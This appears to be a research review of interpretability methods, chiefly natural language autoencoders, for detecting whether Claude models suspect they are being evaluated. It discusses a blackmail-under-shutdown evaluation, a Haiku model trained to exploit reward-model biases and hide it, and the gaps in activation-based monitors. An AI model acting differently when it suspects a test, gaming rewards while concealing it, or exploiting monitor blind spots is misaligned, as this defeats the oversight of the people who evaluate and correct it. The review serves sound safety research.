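Next, the researchers steered the model with a vector computed from two matched prompts, one of which contained an announcement of a test. On all six evaluations, steering towards the announcement raised the readings and steering away lowered them. The rise is weak evidence because they added the vector at every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads, so the verbaliser may simply have described the added vector. The fall is more useful because it suggests that the ordinary readings depend on something in that direction.

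Finally, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. One chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just run the experiment. Readings were equal or lower on all 11. However, some of the differences were within the noise, and an evaluation with almost no readings to begin with was almost certain to show this result.

The percentages are the share of transcripts in which at least one of 50 tokens was flagged, not the probability that the model suspects a test. If flags fell independently, flagging 0.6 per cent of tokens would be enough to flag 26 per cent of transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the measure isn't calibrated and recommend it only for comparisons.

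In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and the researchers watch for blackmail. One description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" where the model wrote nothing about a test. This was also the only evaluation in which the model often wrote down its suspicion, which provides something close to a label for checking the descriptions. The descriptions showed suspicion less often than the model wrote it, partly because they sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. However, they missed the suspicion even at tokens right next to the words that expressed it.

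### What a detector of artificial text would score

Šekrst and Geld argue that a state encoding only that a prompt was artificial or formatted like a benchmark would have moved the same way under all three manipulations. Nobody has run a detector for such a state on these transcripts, but for two of the checks it is easy to work out which way its scores would move.

| Change | Readings of suspicion | Detector of artificial text |
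|---|---|---|
| From ordinary use to evaluations | Under 1% on claude.ai, 16% and 26% on two evaluations | Higher |
| Steering towards or away from a test | Up or down on all six | No change in its score for the prompt; unknown if it reads activations |
| Realistic rewriting | Equal or lower on all 11 | Lower |

The last row is almost true by definition, because the rewriting was meant to make the text look less artificial. The researchers checked the rewriting with a detector of this kind, a separate copy of Claude that compared the two versions without access to activations and often judged the new one more realistic. Only the steering check does much to distinguish the two explanations, and it isn't decisive, because a direction that represents "test" may overlap with one that represents "artificial".

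The examples of graded descriptions add to the doubt. The grader counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as suspicion, but not "Indian chemistry exam format". GPQA is a benchmark of difficult science questions, but a model can recognise a question's source without concluding that someone is testing it now, as a tutor does when a student brings an old exam paper.

However, a model that is sensitive to format may still suspect a test, because format is a good reason to suspect one. A better experiment varies a prompt's purpose and format independently. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this with four kinds of prompt, combining each purpose (evaluation or real use) with each format (benchmark or casual). *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) summarises the result: ordinary probes for test awareness mainly tracked format,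 but probes trained on data that separated the two picked up purpose. The same four kinds of prompt would make a much better test of the autoencoder.

A baseline for how well the text alone separates evaluations from ordinary use would also help. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gives a model a transcript, asks it up to 20 yes-or-no questions about whether the conversation came from an evaluation, and averages the answers. Applying the same procedure to the transcripts from Opus 4.6 would provide that baseline.

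### A model that marks its own suspicion

Donnelly and colleagues created labels by training a model to reveal its suspicion through a coded sign. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on roughly 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that print § whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training removed most talk of evaluation from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers.

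When the prompt identified Qwen as one of these models, it printed the sign on 99.7 per cent of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and in 14.8 per cent of real conversations. The rate was 5.0 per cent on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, so by default the sign seems to depend on exam-like questions. But when the prompt also stated that the interaction was an evaluation, the rate on the same harmful requests rose to 94.3 per cent. The sign therefore depends on more than the format of the question. It is still an imperfect label, because the same statement raised the rate only from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent in simulations that give the model a chance to misbehave as an agent.

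The team then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten linear probes, 22 measures from a method that translates activations into likely words, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation. None predicted the sign consistently better than chance. The team built these tools on the original Qwen, so fine-tuning may have changed the activation patterns the tools would have detected. The comparison did not include natural language autoencoders, but the sign would test them more directly than any of the three checks on Opus 4.6.

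### Hidden motives and stray languages

The strongest evidence for the autoencoder comes from cases where its descriptions led researchers to something they could verify. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user as a native speaker of that language well before the reply began, and before any obvious cue in the message. This prompted the team to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated replies.

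Editing a description can also change what the model does. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the descriptions mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. In another experiment, the model chose even numbers because its prompt offered a reward for them. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it choose odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. The shift toward odd numbers rules out the simplest explanation, that the edit just promotes the words it contains. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may work like a new instruction, in which case the description need not have captured a belief.

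The auditing benchmark measures how useful the autoencoder is in practice. Its target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. The model was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. It then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew these behaviours as documented biases. Without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3 per cent of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

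The gain is large in relative terms, but the agents still failed in more than four out of five attempts. They were also no better at finding the individual behaviours. When agents could search the documents used to plant the motive, without the later training data to distract them, they did well with search alone and the autoencoder added nothing.

It is also unclear where the winning information came from. The verbaliser started as a copy of the planted model, so its weights contained the invented study and could have supplied the study's name. This hardly matters to an auditor, since either source exposes the motive, but it does matter for the claim that the descriptions report what is in the activations. An autoencoder that came from the same model but was trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, which is some evidence that the information came from the activations.

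### Whether descriptions add anything to the input

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, had raised this question about two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an unmodified language model, and LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations. A standard benchmark consists of questions about facts related to the input, such as the currency of a country named in it. Li and colleagues gave the describing model the input text and the question, but no activations.

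| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method did better than the text alone, so success on this benchmark is no evidence that a description conveys anything beyond the text. Li and colleagues then trained a target model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, which the describing model had never seen, and both methods scored zero. After they trained the describing model on the biographies as well, LIT averaged 0.24. But it averaged 0.27 when the target model had not been trained on them, so the answers evidently came from the describing model. Guessing accounts for part of both scores, because each attribute had at most ten possible values.

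The study predates natural language autoencoders, whose verbaliser receives no question and so has no cue for building a plausible answer. That helps, but these autoencoders are more vulnerable in another way, because the verbaliser shares nearly all its knowledge with the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full input would probably score high on the five tasks they used to track training.

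Bazzani and Mossing provide the best evidence on the other side. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the document. The activations therefore contained information that Qwen could not report when asked. But that information was also in the document, and Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone. So whether a description adds anything to the input depends on how much the reader could infer from the input itself.

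When a model suspects it is being tested, developers mainly want to know whether it would have behaved differently without that suspicion, which the transcript doesn't show. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the autoencoder on questions of this form. In one case, the model Gemma misread a short function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed its parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An agent had to predict from a transcript whether such an edit would change the model's behaviour. Neither the autoencoder's descriptions nor two other tools improved the agent's predictions for Gemma or Qwen. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they stated that one led to the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. Several of the autoencoder's developers took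 part in the study, which makes the negative result more credible.

### Use in monitoring

Producing the descriptions also takes a lot of compute. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so nobody can apply it to each token of a long transcript. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the compute needed by describing the average of many activations at once. Averaging helped reveal fabricated facts, which leave traces throughout a passage, but it hid information that appears at only a few tokens. The written suspicions in the blackmail test may have been information of this kind.

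*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic is pursuing such tools anyway. Its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier versions at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only the model's words will miss more. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The evidence supports that caution, because in the blackmail test the method overlooked suspicions that the model had written down. Researchers therefore can't conclude that a model suspects nothing just because no description mentions a test. They can still follow up descriptions that do mention one, as they did with the Russian replies.
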